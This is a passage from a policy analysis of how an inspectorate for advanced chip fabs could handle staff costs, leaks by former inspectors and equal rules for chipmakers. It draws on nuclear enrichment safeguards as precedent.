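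Competitive salaries for fab inspectors would be affordable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put salaries at $80,000 to $130,000 for inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW, and at $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI developers. A fab inspectorate would need people who understand factory software and chip production, who usually earn less than those engineers. Keeping two resident inspectors on duty at each of 20 fabs would take perhaps 100 staff, allowing for leave, training and analysis. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, less than the price of one extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

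Inspectors' later careers are a greater risk. The OPCW limits employment to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. With the same limit, a staff of 100 inspectors would lose about 14 people a year, and the companies they had inspected would be among their most likely employers. Even without stealing a document, a former inspector could save a new employer months of work by revealing which of two methods a competitor had abandoned.

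The inspectorate could offer permanent careers and pay inspectors who leave to stay out of the industry for four years. Domino Theory puts TSMC's lead over Intel and Samsung at three to five years, so much of what an inspector had learned would lose its value during the ban. If 14 inspectors left each year and each was paid $130,000 a year, the payments would eventually cost about $7 million a year. Such a ban would work less well for centrifuges, because designs from the 1970s still helped states build enrichment plants decades later.

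### What equal rules would mean

Centrifuge owners could accept the HSP's rules partly because the same rules bound their competitors. Equal treatment would matter at least as much to chipmakers. TSMC could hardly agree to reveal its wafer counts if Samsung and Intel did not reveal theirs.

Enrichment companies never got full equality, however. Friend reports that delegates at Urenco's 2009 conference complained that about three-quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was in nuclear-weapon states, at plants outside international safeguards. Some called this unfair, and a few thought it undermined the whole idea. Yet Urenco accepted inspection throughout, and its plants at Almelo and Gronau grew to several times their earlier size. A company can evidently tolerate uninspected competitors if the inspections are light enough and its government insists on them.

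Only the HSP participants committed themselves to the approach at first, but inspectors later used it as a model in other countries (Laughter 2009, *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*). Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States could start the same way, with trials at a few fabs. To attract foundries, the United States could accept the inspections in place of some of the paperwork its 2025 rule requires. The trials would produce tested procedures and trained inspectors. They would not reveal what SMIC was making, so they could prepare for a treaty with China but not replace one.

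How equally the rules applied to chipmakers would depend on their wording. A rule for fabs with extreme ultraviolet machines would cover TSMC, Samsung and Intel but not SMIC. The 16/14-nanometre threshold in the American rule would include SMIC. Scher and colleagues define advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, and a threshold there would also cover many plants that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Including less advanced fabs would make the agreement harder to evade, but more owners would have to accept it.

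Even if every fab followed the same rules, the most advanced fabs would be risking the most valuable secrets. SMIC could learn far more from a leak at TSMC than TSMC could from one at SMIC. The United States was in a similar position in 1981, when its centrifuge designs were the most productive. It still offered its planned plant as the test case for inspectors' access, because it wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. TSMC has no comparable reason to go first. Taiwan might have one if the agreement made the island safer, but that would depend mostly on what the United States and China were willing to promise.
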